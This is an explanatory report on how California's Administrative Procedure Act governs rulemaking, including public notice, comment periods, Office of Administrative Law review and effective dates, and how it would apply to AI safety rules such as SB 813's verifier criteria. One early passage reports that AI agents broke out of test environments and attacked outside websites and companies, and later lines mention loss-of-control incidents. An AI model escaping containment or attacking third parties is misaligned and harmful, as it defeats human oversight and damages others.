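# California's rulemaking procedure and AI safety rules: public notice, comment and central legal review

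## What is California's rulemaking procedure, and why does it matter for AI safety?

The rulemaking part of California's Administrative Procedure Act (the California APA), which begins at section 11340 of the Government Code, governs how state agencies make binding rules. An agency announces a proposed rule, takes public comments, and sends the result to a separate state office, the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), which decides whether the rule meets the legal requirements for taking effect. Agencies that regulate hospitals, farms or insurance have followed this procedure for decades, but its use for artificial intelligence is recent.

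A recent law shows how the procedure comes into AI safety. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. It requires the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, to develop criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must do this by January 1, 2028, and publish the criteria on its website. Nine days after signing the bill, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom directed the agency to finish the criteria eight months earlier, by May 1, 2027, and to "publicly post them, as required by law".

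The agency probably can't set its criteria for designated verifiers just by writing a list and posting it online. Section 11340.5 of the California APA, which Ballotpedia's *California Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces, forbids a state agency to issue, use or enforce any criterion that amounts to a regulation unless the agency has adopted it through the Act's procedure. Statewide criteria for which firms may call themselves designated verifiers look much like a regulation. Neither SB 813 nor the executive order exempts them or mentions the California APA. A firm that the agency rejected could argue that the criteria had no legal force because the agency had never adopted them properly.

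SB 813 alone has modest stakes, since no AI developer has to hire a verifier, but California is now considering much stronger measures. Newsom vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes his change of course to public alarm over AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. In November his administration released recommendations under which the state would replace companies in setting baseline safety standards for all AI developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successor without human input.

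Four lawmakers have drafted bills that draw on these recommendations. On December 1 Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could start administrative work before the bills pass, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. If the bills pass, someone will have to write the standards, and the California APA will largely determine how.

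### Statutes, regulations, guidance and orders

A statute is a law that the Legislature passes, normally with the governor's signature. SB 813 and SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, are both statutes. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Among other things, it requires the largest AI developers to write, follow and publish a framework that describes how they manage the risks of their most advanced models.

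A regulation is a rule of general application that a state agency adopts under a power given by statute, and it binds companies much as a statute does. The California APA itself gives agencies almost no rulemaking power, so an agency must find that power in another statute. The regulation must stay within the limits of that statute and be reasonably necessary to carry it out. A regulation that conflicts with its statute is invalid, even if it is sensible.

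The Act defines a regulation broadly. Section 11342.600 covers "every rule, regulation, order, or standard of general application" that an agency adopts to implement, interpret or make specific the law it administers. It also covers amendments and revisions. This matters for AI because changing even one number in an existing regulation legally counts as making another regulation.

Guidance is an agency's advice about how it reads the law or what good practice looks like. A company does not break the law just by ignoring it. Agencies like guidance because they can write it quickly, and they may be tempted to treat it as binding. The California APA's ban on unadopted rules explicitly covers guidelines, bulletins, manuals and instructions, so an agency cannot avoid the rulemaking procedure by giving a rule a different title. Lawyers call a rule that skipped the required procedure an underground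 regulation.

The Act's definition of a regulation includes orders, but only those of general application, and section 11340.9 exempts rules directed at a specifically named person or group that do not apply generally throughout the state. The emergency shutdown in the November recommendations would be an order to a particular party, so if a statute gave the state that power, an official could tell one developer to switch off one model without first inviting public comment. A general rule about when any developer must shut down a model would ordinarily have to go through the procedure. The state may therefore be able to act quickly against one company while taking longer to tell the whole industry what it expects.

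### Why legislatures hand the details to agencies

Modern governments ordinarily rely on delegation, in which a legislature gives an agency the power to fill in or update a law's requirements. Capitol Weekly's *The life cycle of a California regulation* counts more than 200 state bodies that can adopt regulations and more than 60,000 regulations in effect. According to the California Office of Administrative Law, when the Legislature creates or changes a program, it often leaves the agency in charge to implement the change, and the agency must usually adopt regulations to do so.

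Rulemaking matters partly because it fills in details that a statute leaves open. SB 813, which runs to about 1,700 words, requires the agency to consider, among other things, whether a verifier employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", but it does not define "sufficient". Legislators could have debated which degrees, test results or years of experience would be enough, but they left that to the agency.

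Expertise is another reason, though it is a weaker one than usual for AI. A health department employs doctors, and an air quality board employs chemists, but the people who know most about the newest AI models mostly work for the companies that build them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, starts from this fact. It describes SB 53 as leaving companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. SB 813 addresses the same shortage by requiring the agency to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Under both approaches, the state gets much of its knowledge from the industry it means to oversee, which makes it more important that outsiders can see and challenge how the agency uses that knowledge.

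The argument most relevant to AI is that agencies can update rules more easily than legislatures can. To change a statute, a bill has to pass both houses and get past the governor. GovBuddy lists 48 actions in the history of SB 813, even though the bill passed its last vote without opposition. An agency can change its rules without a bill, and SB 813 relies on this by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them to reflect technological developments, among other things.

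However, the advantage of delegation is smaller than it looks if the criteria are a regulation, because each substantive revision must also go through the California APA unless an exception applies. The state then needs a new rulemaking instead of a new bill, so the time saved depends on how long the rulemaking takes.

SB 813 contains no general grant of power to adopt regulations. AB 1405, a companion law of the same day on the registration of AI auditors, lets the Government Operations Agency adopt whatever regulations are reasonably necessary for its purposes (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Legislature therefore knew how to write such a clause but did not include one in SB 813.

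### Notice, comment and outside review

Three features define the California model. First, to open a rulemaking, the agency must publish a notice of proposed action in the California Regulatory Notice Register, a state periodical, and make the proposed text and the reasons for it available. Second, it must give the public at least 45 days to comment in writing, and must respond to relevant comments by changing the rule or explaining why it has not. Third, it must submit the whole file to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), whose lawyers have 30 working days to approve or disapprove it.

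Many governments publish proposals and take comments. The last step is more distinctive, because an office that did not write the rule can stop it. OAL's lawyers review legal questions, such as whether a statute authorizes the rule and whether the people who must obey it can understand it. They may not replace the agency's judgment about substance with their own. For example, OAL could not reject a poor safety test for AI models merely because a better one existed, if the agency had the authority to adopt the test, wrote it clearly and justified it in the file.

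The Office of Administrative Law (OAL) would be less of an outside reviewer than usual for AI verification criteria. By statute, it sits within the Government Operations Agency, which must write those criteria under SB 813. OAL is separate from the state's insurance regulator, for example, but here it would be reviewing its own parent agency's work. The governor, who appoints OAL's director subject to confirmation by the state Senate, has also publicly set that agency a deadline. Nothing suggests that OAL's lawyers would review the criteria less strictly as a result.

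### Where the procedure came from

From the 1940s, California had rules on notice and public hearings for regulations, but no one had the job of reading every regulation and rejecting the bad ones. The Legislature created the Office of Administrative Law (OAL) to do this in a 1979 statute, and the office opened in 1980.

The Legislature listed its complaints in section 11340, which is still law. It found "unprecedented growth in the number of administrative regulations", and the language of those regulations often confused the people who had to comply. It also found that agencies had spent substantial time and money on regulations without establishing that they were needed. Small businesses were hurt most because they could not afford experts to interpret the rules. No central office had the power and duty to check that regulations were clear, authorized by statute and consistent with other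 law.

The Legislature gave OAL's review two aims, to reduce the number of regulations and to improve the quality of those adopted. It also told agencies to prefer performance standards to prescriptive ones wherever performance standards would work as well with less burden. A performance standard states an objective and the criteria for meeting it, while a prescriptive standard specifies the only permitted means. For example, a rule that an AI developer must be able to halt a model within a given number of minutes would be a performance standard, and a rule that required a particular switching mechanism would be prescriptive. The Legislature objected that prescriptive rules discourage innovation and research. Such rules also tend to become outdated faster, which is a greater concern for people writing AI rules now than it was for regulators in 1979.

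The reformers worried that agencies regulated too much and too carelessly, so they created a procedure that slows rulemaking. The people now pressing for AI standards mostly worry that the state will act too late.

### Capability rules

The difficulty is greatest for rules whose duties depend on what an AI model can do, or on a stand-in for that, such as the computing power used to train it. These can be called capability rules.

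SB 53 uses computing power as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes computing that a developer uses for later fine-tuning, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have large revenues. A company can estimate the count before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation, so a model below the threshold may come to do what only models above it could do when the Legislature chose the number. The threshold is in the statute, so only the Legislature can change it.

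The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would lead to the other type, a rule based on tested abilities. Suppose a statute allowed an agency to restrict any model that can design its own successor without human input. To enforce this, the agency would have to specify which tests demonstrate the ability, what score counts as passing, and who runs the tests. Such a rule targets the danger directly, while computing power is only a proxy for it. But the tests may be out of date within months, either because every new model passes them or because researchers learn that they measured the wrong thing.

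SB 53 is an early example of how quickly this can happen. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state under a definition that took effect in January 2026. Less than nine months later, in the State of California's September order, Newsom asked for recommendations to widen the definition to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that large developers had recently reported.

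Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies, while a delayed one may leave society exposed to serious harm. The California APA offers some protection against premature rules, because an agency must state its reasons and hear from critics before it binds anyone. But these steps take time, and the agency may have to repeat them when the models change, so the procedure can also make a harmful delay more likely. Whether a procedure developed around slower-changing subjects can work for AI depends on how long its steps take in practice, what public comments and OAL's review add, and whether the law already provides quicker routes that an agency could use without giving up those protections.

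## How does a proposed regulation become law, step by step?

Under the regular procedure, an agency drafts its rule at its own pace, then publishes it and takes it through a formal process with fixed minimum periods. That process is a minimum under section 11346 of the Government Code (reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 11346*), and other statutes can add steps. A later statute can remove or change steps only if it does so expressly. An agency therefore can't assume it is exempt because a new law doesn't mention the procedure or sets a tight deadline.

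### Before the formal process starts

Most rulemakings begin with a new statute, but sections 11340.6 and 11340.7 let anyone petition an agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *What is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)?*, a letter is enough if it identifies the change, the reason for it and the agency's power to make it. Within 30 days, the agency must either deny the petition and give its reasons in writing or schedule a public hearing. For example, an AI safety group could use a petition to get a written answer about an outdated test, but could not make the agency agree.

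Agencies must also send the California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) a yearly projection of their rulemaking, which OAL publishes (Section 11017.6). OAL's *Rulemaking Calendar* shows that the 2026 projections did not come out until the March 27 edition of the state's Notice Register.

While drafting a regulation, an agency may hold workshops or circulate early versions, mostly at its own discretion under section 11346. But if the proposals are too complex or too numerous to review easily during the comment period, section 11346.45 requires the agency to hold public discussions beforehand with the parties who would have to comply. Safety standards for AI developers would probably meet that description. However, under the text in Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009), an agency that skips the discussions only has to explain why in its records, and neither OAL nor a court can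 enforce the requirement.

The Act sets no deadline for this stage. The one-year limit on a rulemaking starts only when the agency publishes its notice, so an agency that expects opposition has good reason to settle as much as it can beforehand.

### The opening documents

An agency needs at least four documents to open the formal process: the notice of proposed action, the proposed text, the initial statement of reasons and a fiscal statement.

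Section 11346.5 requires the agency to cite in its notice the statute that gives it power to act, summarize in plain English what the rule would change, describe the costs a typical business would face, and give a contact person and a deadline for comments. *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, guidance from the California Office of Administrative Law, warns agencies that the plain-English summary, called the informative digest, sets the parameters of the whole rulemaking. If the agency later wants to make a change that readers of the notice could not have expected, it has to publish another notice.

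The proposed text marks additions to and deletions from the existing regulations. Under section 11346.2, the agency must write the text in plain English and avoid technical terms as far as possible, which will be awkward for rules about how to test AI models. After each section, the agency lists the statutes that authorize it.

The initial statement of reasons usually takes the most work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 617* (2011) expanded what the statement must contain. The agency has to describe the problem, explain why each provision is reasonably necessary to solve it, list the expected benefits, identify every study or report it relies on, and say which reasonable alternatives it rejected and why. If the rule would mandate a specific technology or procedure, the agency must also consider a performance standard as an alternative.

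Suppose the Government Operations Agency wanted to require designated AI verifiers to employ people with five years' experience testing models. It would have to explain why it needed a minimum and why two years would not be enough, and give its evidence. Someone would certainly question the five-year figure, because there were few models worth testing in this way five years ago.

The fiscal statement is a Department of Finance form, STD. 399, that estimates the costs to businesses and government. The agency's highest-ranking official or a delegate must sign it.

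Every agency must also assess the rule's economic effects under section 11346.3, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research database. For an ordinary regulation, the agency estimates whether the rule would create or eliminate jobs and businesses in the state, whether it would affect the expansion of existing businesses, and how it would benefit health, worker safety and the environment. The agency may take this information from existing state publications. A regulation can require reports from businesses only if the agency finds this necessary for the health, safety or welfare of the people of California, which matters for AI because many proposals would require developers to report to the state.

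### Extra analysis for major regulations

Section 11342.548 defines a major regulation as one that the agency estimates will have an economic impact of more than $50 million on California businesses and individuals. The Legislature set this threshold in 2011, and the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1123*, a 2026 bill, describes it as current law.

Under Department of Finance rules, reprinted in the California Department of General Services' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for Major Regulations* (2014), a regulation is major if its impact exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period up to a year after full implementation. This threshold is easier to cross than it sounds because the agency counts indirect effects and may not subtract offsetting benefits. A rule that costs businesses $60 million and saves them $70 million is therefore major. SB 1123 proposed requiring agencies to factor in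 the offsets. A mandatory safety standard for AI developers could easily exceed the threshold, for instance if it delayed the release of a widely used model by a few weeks.

For a major regulation, the agency must prepare a longer study, the standardized regulatory impact analysis, and send it to Finance before filing its notice. By February 1 each year, agencies give Finance a list of the major regulations they expect to propose that year. The analysis must reach Finance at least 60 days before the agency files its notice, or 90 days if the regulation is not on the list. Finance has 30 days to comment, and the agency must include a summary of the comments and its response in the notice. The agency must also ask affected parties about alternatives before it files.

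The study must cover jobs, businesses, investment, incentives for innovation and the state's competitive position. The Department of Finance expects a method that can trace how spending in one industry affects others, as a federal regional model does. Such a model can estimate the cost of compliance staff and delayed products, but it is much less useful for estimating the main benefit of an AI safety rule, which is a lower chance of a rare disaster. Agencies may describe benefits in words when they cannot quantify them, but the published figures are still likely to make the rule look worse than the full case would.

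That imbalance need not prevent a rule from becoming law. Section 11346.3 provides that these analyses are meant to inform the agency and the public, "not reassess statutory policy", so opponents can't use a poor cost estimate to reopen what the Legislature decided. If an agency does the analysis badly, the "exclusive remedy" is for OAL to send the regulation back, according to section 11349.1 as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*.

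### Publication and public comment

OAL publishes the Notice Register every Friday, even on holidays, with issues scheduled for Christmas Day 2026 and New Year's Day 2027. An agency must get its notice to OAL by 5 p.m. on the Tuesday ten days before publication. OAL then has three working days to check that the notice meets the Act's requirements, and section 11346.4 allows it to refuse to publish one that does not.

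The agency also posts the notice on its website and mails it to everyone who has asked for such notices. It must send copies to a representative number of small businesses that the rule is likely to affect, or to their trade associations. According to Counsel Stack's text of section 11346.4, failure to mail the notice to a particular person does not invalidate the rule, so people who care about a subject have good reason to check the Register themselves.

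The 45-day minimum for written comments includes weekends. The California Office of Administrative Law's *California Regulatory Notice Register Publication Schedule* (2026) explains that a legal day runs from midnight to midnight, so the agency must accept comments until the end of the 45th day. If that day is a state holiday, the deadline moves to the next business day.

On December 4, 2026, for example, CalPrivacy (2026), the state's privacy regulator, opened formal comment on rules for opt-out preference signals, which people can use to tell websites not to sell their data. For a notice published in that day's Register, the 45th day is January 18, 2027, which is Martin Luther King Jr. Day, so the earliest lawful deadline is January 19.

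Under section 11346.8, an agency doesn't have to hold a public hearing unless an interested person requests one in writing at least 15 days before the comment period closes. The agency may limit how long people speak, but it must accept both oral and written statements. If a speaker raises a new issue and someone asks for time to respond, the Legislature encourages the agency to consider allowing it but doesn't require it to.

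### Changing the proposal

Agencies often revise a proposal after reading the comments. The next step depends on how much the revision changes the rule's meaning and whether the public could have anticipated the change.

An agency can correct grammar or make other changes that have no legal effect without reopening public comment. A change that alters what the rule requires must be "sufficiently related" to the original proposal, and the agency must make the full revised text available, with the changes marked, for at least 15 days before adopting it. These revisions are called "15-day changes." The agency sends them to everyone who commented, testified or asked for updates, and posts them online. It doesn't have to hold another hearing, and it needs to consider only comments about the changes. It can repeat the process any number of times within the one-year limit.

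Under the California Code of Regulations' *Section 42 Sufficiently Related Changes*, a change is sufficiently related to the original proposal if a reasonable person directly affected by the rule could have foreseen it from the notice. If a substantial change fails this test, the agency must publish a new notice and take comments for another 45 days. The California Office of Administrative Law describes such changes as uncommon.

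The test could matter a great deal for capability rules. Suppose a proposal applied safety duties to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If commenters persuaded the agency to raise or lower that number, a 15-day round would probably be enough, because anyone affected could see that the number might change. If the agency instead replaced the number with a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, the rule could cover a small developer with a cheap but capable model, who might have ignored the original notice because the model was far below the computing threshold. The agency would probably have to start again if the notice discussed only computing power. It would have a better case for a 15-day round if the notice had presented the aim as identifying dangerous models and the statement of reasons had discussed ability tests as an alternative. An agency that expects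 the science to change therefore has good reason to draft its notice broadly.

New evidence can also require another comment period, even when the text stays the same. Under section 11347.1, an agency that relies on a study it had not previously identified must make the study available for comment for at least 15 days. Researchers constantly publish new evaluations of AI models, so an agency writing a capability rule would often face this requirement. The agency can combine this notice with notice of revised text, as the California Air Resources Board did in July 2026 for its corporate climate disclosure rules (CARB, 2026).

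### Answering comments and closing the file

After the agency settles the text, it writes the final statement of reasons. Section 11346.9 requires the agency to summarize and answer each objection or recommendation about the proposal. According to the California Office of Administrative Law, the agency must show that it "understood and considered" each comment.

The agency can answer repetitive comments as a group and dismiss irrelevant ones together, so its workload depends more on how many different points people raise than on how many people write. A thousand copies of the same letter may need only one reply, while a ten-page submission with twenty separate technical objections needs an answer to each.

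The final statement goes into the rulemaking file, along with all the comments, the studies, each version of the text and a record of any hearing. An official must declare under penalty of perjury that the file is complete. The public can inspect the file from the day the notice appears, and if someone sues, a court reviews the rule on the same record. AI developers can benefit from this access, but a company that includes test results in a comment should assume that its competitors will read them.

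The agency must send the completed file to OAL within one year of the notice. If it misses this deadline, section 11346.4 requires it to issue a new notice and repeat the comment process. An agency that drops the proposal before then publishes a notice of that decision under section 11347 and can propose the same rule later.

### OAL's review and the effective date

OAL has 30 working days, not counting weekends and state holidays, to complete its legal review, starting only once the file is complete. OAL has three working days to point out anything missing, and if it does, the file does not count as submitted until the agency fixes the problem.

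Under section 11349.3, as reproduced by FindLaw, OAL sends a regulation it approves to the Secretary of State for filing. If OAL does not act by the deadline, the regulation counts as approved. If OAL disapproves, it must return the regulation with its reasons and follow up with a detailed written decision within seven calendar days. An agency can ask for its file back before OAL decides, but it must resubmit within the original year or go through notice and comment again.

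Approval does not usually bring the rule into force immediately. Section 11343.4, which Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 11343.4* sets out in full, creates four effective dates a year:

| Filed with the Secretary of State | In force |
|---|---|
| September 1 to November 30 | January 1 |
| December 1 to the end of February | April 1 |
| March 1 to May 31 | July 1 |
| June 1 to August 31 | October 1 |

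The wait is therefore one to four months. Before 2013, a regulation took effect on the 30th day after filing (*New Law Lets A Thousand Rules Bloom, But Only Quarterly*, 2013). Quarterly dates make it easier for businesses to keep track of new rules, but they delay when the rules take effect.

A statute can set a different effective date, and the agency can choose a later one or, if it shows good cause, ask OAL for an earlier one. The section also exempts certain rules of the Fish and Game Commission. OAL publishes a long list of these exceptions every year. For example, two sets of rules from the state's Department of Justice were filed on April 3, 2026. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Other Effective Dates* lists the rules on gun show inspections as effective that day. The California Office of Administrative Law's *July 1 Effective Date* lists the rules for CalVECHS, a background-check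 service, which took effect almost three months later.

### A calendar for one rule

The following calendar applies these steps to a regulation whose notice reaches OAL on Tuesday, December 29, 2026. It assumes that the agency needs two weeks of work after each comment period, revises the text once, receives no hearing request and sends OAL a complete file. It also assumes that the regulation is not major, and that OAL uses all of its 30 working days and files the regulation on the day it approves it.

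| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency files notice with OAL | December 29, 2026 | | Register deadline |
| OAL publishes notice | January 8, 2027 | 10 | Register schedule |
| Comments close | February 22 | 45 | Section 11346.4 |
| Agency posts 15-day changes | March 8 | 14 | Assumption |
| Second comment period ends | March 23 | 15 | Section 11346.8 |
| Agency sends file to OAL | April 6 | 14 | Assumption |
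| OAL's decision due | May 18 | 42 | Section 11349.3 |
| Rule in force | July 1 | 44 | Section 11343.4 |

The process takes 184 days, about six months, not counting the drafting beforehand. Public comment takes 60 of those days. OAL's review and the wait for the next quarterly date take another 86, and nobody can change the text during that time without reopening the process.

The governor's deadline for the AI verification criteria is May 1, 2027. If the Government Operations Agency treated the criteria as a regulation and filed its notice on December 29, OAL could still be reviewing them on May 1. To be sure they took effect by then, the agency would have to finish the comment period without substantially revising them and persuade OAL to allow an early effective date.

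### What adds time

Small changes to the assumptions can move the effective date by three months or not at all. Each row below changes one assumption in the calendar and keeps the pace of the other steps the same.

| Change | OAL's decision due | In force |
|---|---|---|
| No revision after the first comments | April 20 | July 1 |
| A second round of 15-day changes | June 17 | October 1 |
| File sent on April 19 instead of April 6 | June 1 | October 1 |
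| A new 45-day notice instead of 15-day changes | June 29 | October 1 |
| Major regulation, with the analysis sent to Finance on December 7, 2026 | June 30 | October 1 |

The last row assumes that the agency puts the rule on its 2027 list by February 1, so that 60 days' lead time is enough. It also assumes that the analysis is finished by early December, which would take most agencies a lot of preparation.

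Because of the quarterly effective dates, skipping the revision doesn't make the rule take effect sooner unless the agency can show good cause for an earlier date. The rule takes effect on July 1 either way, so the agency might as well use the time to improve the text. But if the agency sends the file 13 days late, OAL's deadline falls on June 1, just after the cutoff, and the rule may have to wait until October.

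The two weeks of agency work are probably the most optimistic assumption in the calendar above. CARB's board approved its climate disclosure rules at a hearing on February 26, 2026, but the agency did not post the 15-day changes until July 27, five months later. Comments on the changes closed on August 11. The law firm WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that OAL approved the rules on October 12 and that they took effect the same day. Without an exception to the quarterly dates, they would have had to wait until January 1, 2027. Even with the exception, the rules took effect about seven and a half months after the hearing, compared with a little over four months for the equivalent part of the calendar, from the close of comments to July 1.

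The Act leaves room for such delays. If a notice is published on January 8, 2027, the agency could send its file to OAL as late as the first week of January 2028. OAL's decision would then be due in late February, and the rule would take effect on April 1, 15 months after the agency filed its notice. The agency would still have met every deadline.

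## What does the Office of Administrative Law check, and what can it stop?

When an agency submits a finished rule, OAL's lawyers check whether it meets six standards and whether the agency followed the required steps. Section 11349.1, in Counsel Stack's text, limits their review to the rule and the agency's file, and requires them to approve any rule that passes. OAL can therefore stop a rule that is unclear, unauthorized or poorly supported, but it can't reject one for being unwise policy.

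### The six standards

Public.Law's *Government Code section 11349* gives the legal definitions, which amount to these questions:

| Standard | What OAL asks |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Does substantial evidence in the file show that the statute's purpose requires this rule? |
| Authority | Does a law permit or oblige the agency to adopt the rule? |
| Clarity | Will the people whom the rule directly affects easily understand it? |
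| Consistency | Does the rule agree with existing statutes, court decisions and other law? |
| Reference | Which statute, court decision or other law does the rule carry out? |
| Nonduplication | Does the rule serve the same purpose as a statute or another regulation? |

An agency meets the authority and reference standards mainly by citing the right laws after each section of its rule. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *OAL Review for Compliance with the Six Substantive Standards* (2023), the office's lawyers presume that an agency has authority if it cites a statute that permits the rule. That presumption is not enough if the agency has stretched the statute, a commenter has challenged its power, or a court has read the statute differently.

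When a statute gives an agency a duty, courts generally infer the power to adopt the regulations needed to carry it out, unless the Legislature clearly meant to withhold that power. The Government Operations Agency could therefore probably cite its duty under SB 813 to develop criteria for AI verifiers as authority for regulations.

One of the state Department of Social Services' rules for its housing programs applied "notwithstanding any other law". In its *Decision of Disapproval of Regulatory Action* (2026), the California Office of Administrative Law found that the department had exceeded its authority, because none of the statutes it cited let it override other laws.

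The consistency standard lets an agency add requirements that the statute lacks, as long as they serve the statute's purpose and people can comply with both. But an agency can't use a definition to rewrite the statute. In a California Office of Administrative Law *Decision of Disapproval of Regulatory Action* (2025), the New Motor Vehicle Board had proposed to define "administrative law judge" so that it would have 30 days to file certain proposed decisions, instead of the ten the statute gave it. Agencies also propose rules that conflict with laws they don't administer, such as the Public Records Act. An AI regulator could easily make that mistake by promising developers to keep their test results secret.

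Nonduplication is the least demanding standard. An agency may repeat a statute's words if it identifies the overlap and shows that the repetition makes the rule clearer. For example, an AI regulation could restate SB 53's definition of a frontier developer so that readers don't have to look it up.

Most problems in OAL's review concern clarity and necessity. OAL judges clarity from the viewpoint of the people who must obey or enforce the rule, or who gain or lose from it in a way the general public does not, so a rule can use technical terms they already know. OAL presumes that a rule is unclear if it has more than one reasonable meaning, conflicts with the agency's own description of it, or leaves an unfamiliar term undefined. The same applies if the rule has bad grammar, a confusing format or a citation that doesn't clearly identify a published document.

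The necessity standard applies to each provision separately. The Legislature added the "substantial evidence" test in 1982. In a letter that year, Assemblymember Leo McCarthy explained that speculation does not count and that the agency must weigh evidence that goes against its choice. But the agency doesn't have to show that its choice was the best one.

OAL also checks procedure. According to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1204* (2026), a bill analysis, OAL must return a regulation if the agency skipped its cost estimates, its economic assessment or its analysis of alternatives. Opponents of a rule look for procedural mistakes too. In April 2026, Consumer Watchdog urged OAL in *Written Objections to Commissioner’s Addendum to the Rulemaking Record* (2026) to disapprove an insurance regulation, arguing that the state's insurance commissioner had improperly added new information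 to the file.

### The limit on the office

The Legislature wrote that neither OAL nor a court should "substitute its judgment for that of the rulemaking agency" on the content of a regulation (section 11340.1, reproduced by Ballotpedia). OAL's own regulations apply this to evidence, so OAL can't dispute an agency's choice just because the information in the file would also support a different one, according to the California Globe, a news site.

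OAL's lawyers may look only at the rulemaking file, so they can't call an AI researcher to ask which of two safety tests is better. They also don't weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, unlike the White House office that reviews major federal rules.

### Two rules that failed

In January 2025, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) submitted changes to the Low Carbon Fuel Standard, a program that gives suppliers credits for cleaner transport fuels. The California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) disapproved them on February 18. Its *Decision of Disapproval of Regulatory Action* (2025) lists 26 clarity failures over 22 pages.

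Many of the objections concerned the word "may". Under the rule, CARB's executive officer "may" approve a certification system that met the listed criteria, and OAL asked when the officer would reject one that did. The officer could also assign a fuel a stricter value using "satellite-based remote sensing data", among other things, and OAL found this too vague for companies to know how CARB would decide.

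Two other objections bear directly on AI. The rule required station owners to calculate refueling capacity with the "most recent" version of a model called HyCap, and OAL told CARB to give a version date instead. CARB had also written its own procedure for correcting the calculators that suppliers use to work out a fuel's emissions. Under it, the executive officer would post a correction for 45 days of public comment and then approve it. OAL objected to gaps in this procedure, such as the lack of a date when suppliers would have to switch to a corrected calculator. It also said that substantive changes to the calculators would still have to meet the California APA's requirements.

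The other rule, proposed in 2024 by the state's Department of Health Care Access and Information, would have charged people $100 to apply for health payment data. The department thought the fee would deter frivolous applicants without putting off serious ones. In its *Decision of Disapproval of Regulatory Action* (2024), the California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) accepted the case for a fee but rejected the rule partly because the department had not justified the amount. Part of the reason is specific to fees, because California courts require an agency to relate a fee to its costs. But an agency that sets a passing score for an AI test should also expect OAL to ask why it chose that number.

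The department had also reserved the right to impose extra conditions for "good cause". It had explained the term in its statement of reasons, and OAL told it to put the explanation in the regulation itself.

### How often OAL disapproves rules

Micheli (2025), in *Disapproval vs Withdrawal of Regulations*, estimates that about a dozen of the 600 to 700 rulemakings each year, or about 2 percent, are disapproved or withdrawn. Lack of clarity is the most common reason, followed by lack of necessity.

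The true rate may be higher for ordinary rules. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Recent Actions* listed 73 filings that OAL had acted on in the 45 days to late November 2026, many of them emergency rules, minor corrections or filings that OAL only had to print. Three of the 36 regular rulemakings were second attempts, including CARB's climate disclosure rule, which OAL approved in October. That pace would mean about two dozen second attempts a year, though a single 45-day list is a small sample.

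### After a disapproval

An agency has 120 days after receiving OAL's written decision to correct and resubmit the rule. If the corrections change what the rule requires, the agency must give the public another 15 days to comment on them. It must also revise any earlier answers to comments that no longer fit the text.

A disapproval can delay a rule by months. In the calendar in the previous section, OAL's decision was due on May 18, 2027, and the rule would have taken effect on July 1. If OAL disapproved the rule on May 18 and sent its written decision a week later, the agency would have until September 22 to resubmit. OAL's second decision could then come as late as early November, in which case the rule would take effect six months late, on January 1, 2028, which is also the statutory deadline for the AI verification criteria. If the agency fixed the problems within eight weeks, the rule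 could take effect on October 1.

An agency that learns its rule will be disapproved can withdraw it first. But if the agency's one-year limit has almost run out, it may be better off accepting the disapproval, which gives it 120 days to revise and resubmit the rule.

The agency can also appeal OAL's decision to the governor. According to *What Are Rulemaking Appeals to the Governor's Office?* (Micheli, 2023), the agency has ten days after receiving the written decision to request review, OAL has ten days to respond, and the governor's office then has 15 days to decide. If the governor sides with the agency, OAL must immediately send the rule for filing, and the governor must give the Legislature written reasons.

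An appeal could therefore be over in 35 days, well before the resubmission deadline. When Micheli wrote, no agency had appealed since 2007. Most clarity problems are easier to fix than to argue about, and a governor has little to gain from publicly defending an unclear rule. An agency might be more willing to appeal over an urgent AI rule, especially if OAL had rejected it for lacking evidence that the agency could not quickly supply.

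Until now, OAL has told only the agency about a disapproval. From January 1, 2027, Senate Bill 1204 will require OAL to report each disapproval and its reasons to the Legislature within 60 days, according to *Governor Signs Senate Bill 1204, Strengthening Transparency and Oversight of State Regulations*, from the Office of Senator Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh. Lawmakers who set a deadline for an AI rule will be able to see whether the agency missed it through neglect or because OAL sent the rule back.

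### Review in court

OAL's approval doesn't protect a rule from a lawsuit. Section 11350 lets any interested person ask a superior court to declare a regulation invalid, and the court must disregard OAL's approval when it decides.

According to the California Office of Administrative Law's guide, judges decide for themselves whether the statute permits the rule, but they give some weight to the agency's reading. They give it more weight when the question depends on technical expertise, and when the agency has been careful and consistent over time. An AI regulator that kept changing its view of which models a statute covers might lose some of that deference, even if it had good reasons each time.

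Courts are more lenient on whether the evidence supports the rule. They look at the same closed file that OAL saw and ask whether the rule is arbitrary or lacks evidentiary support. A developer that wanted to challenge a test score would therefore have to get its evidence into the file during the comment period.

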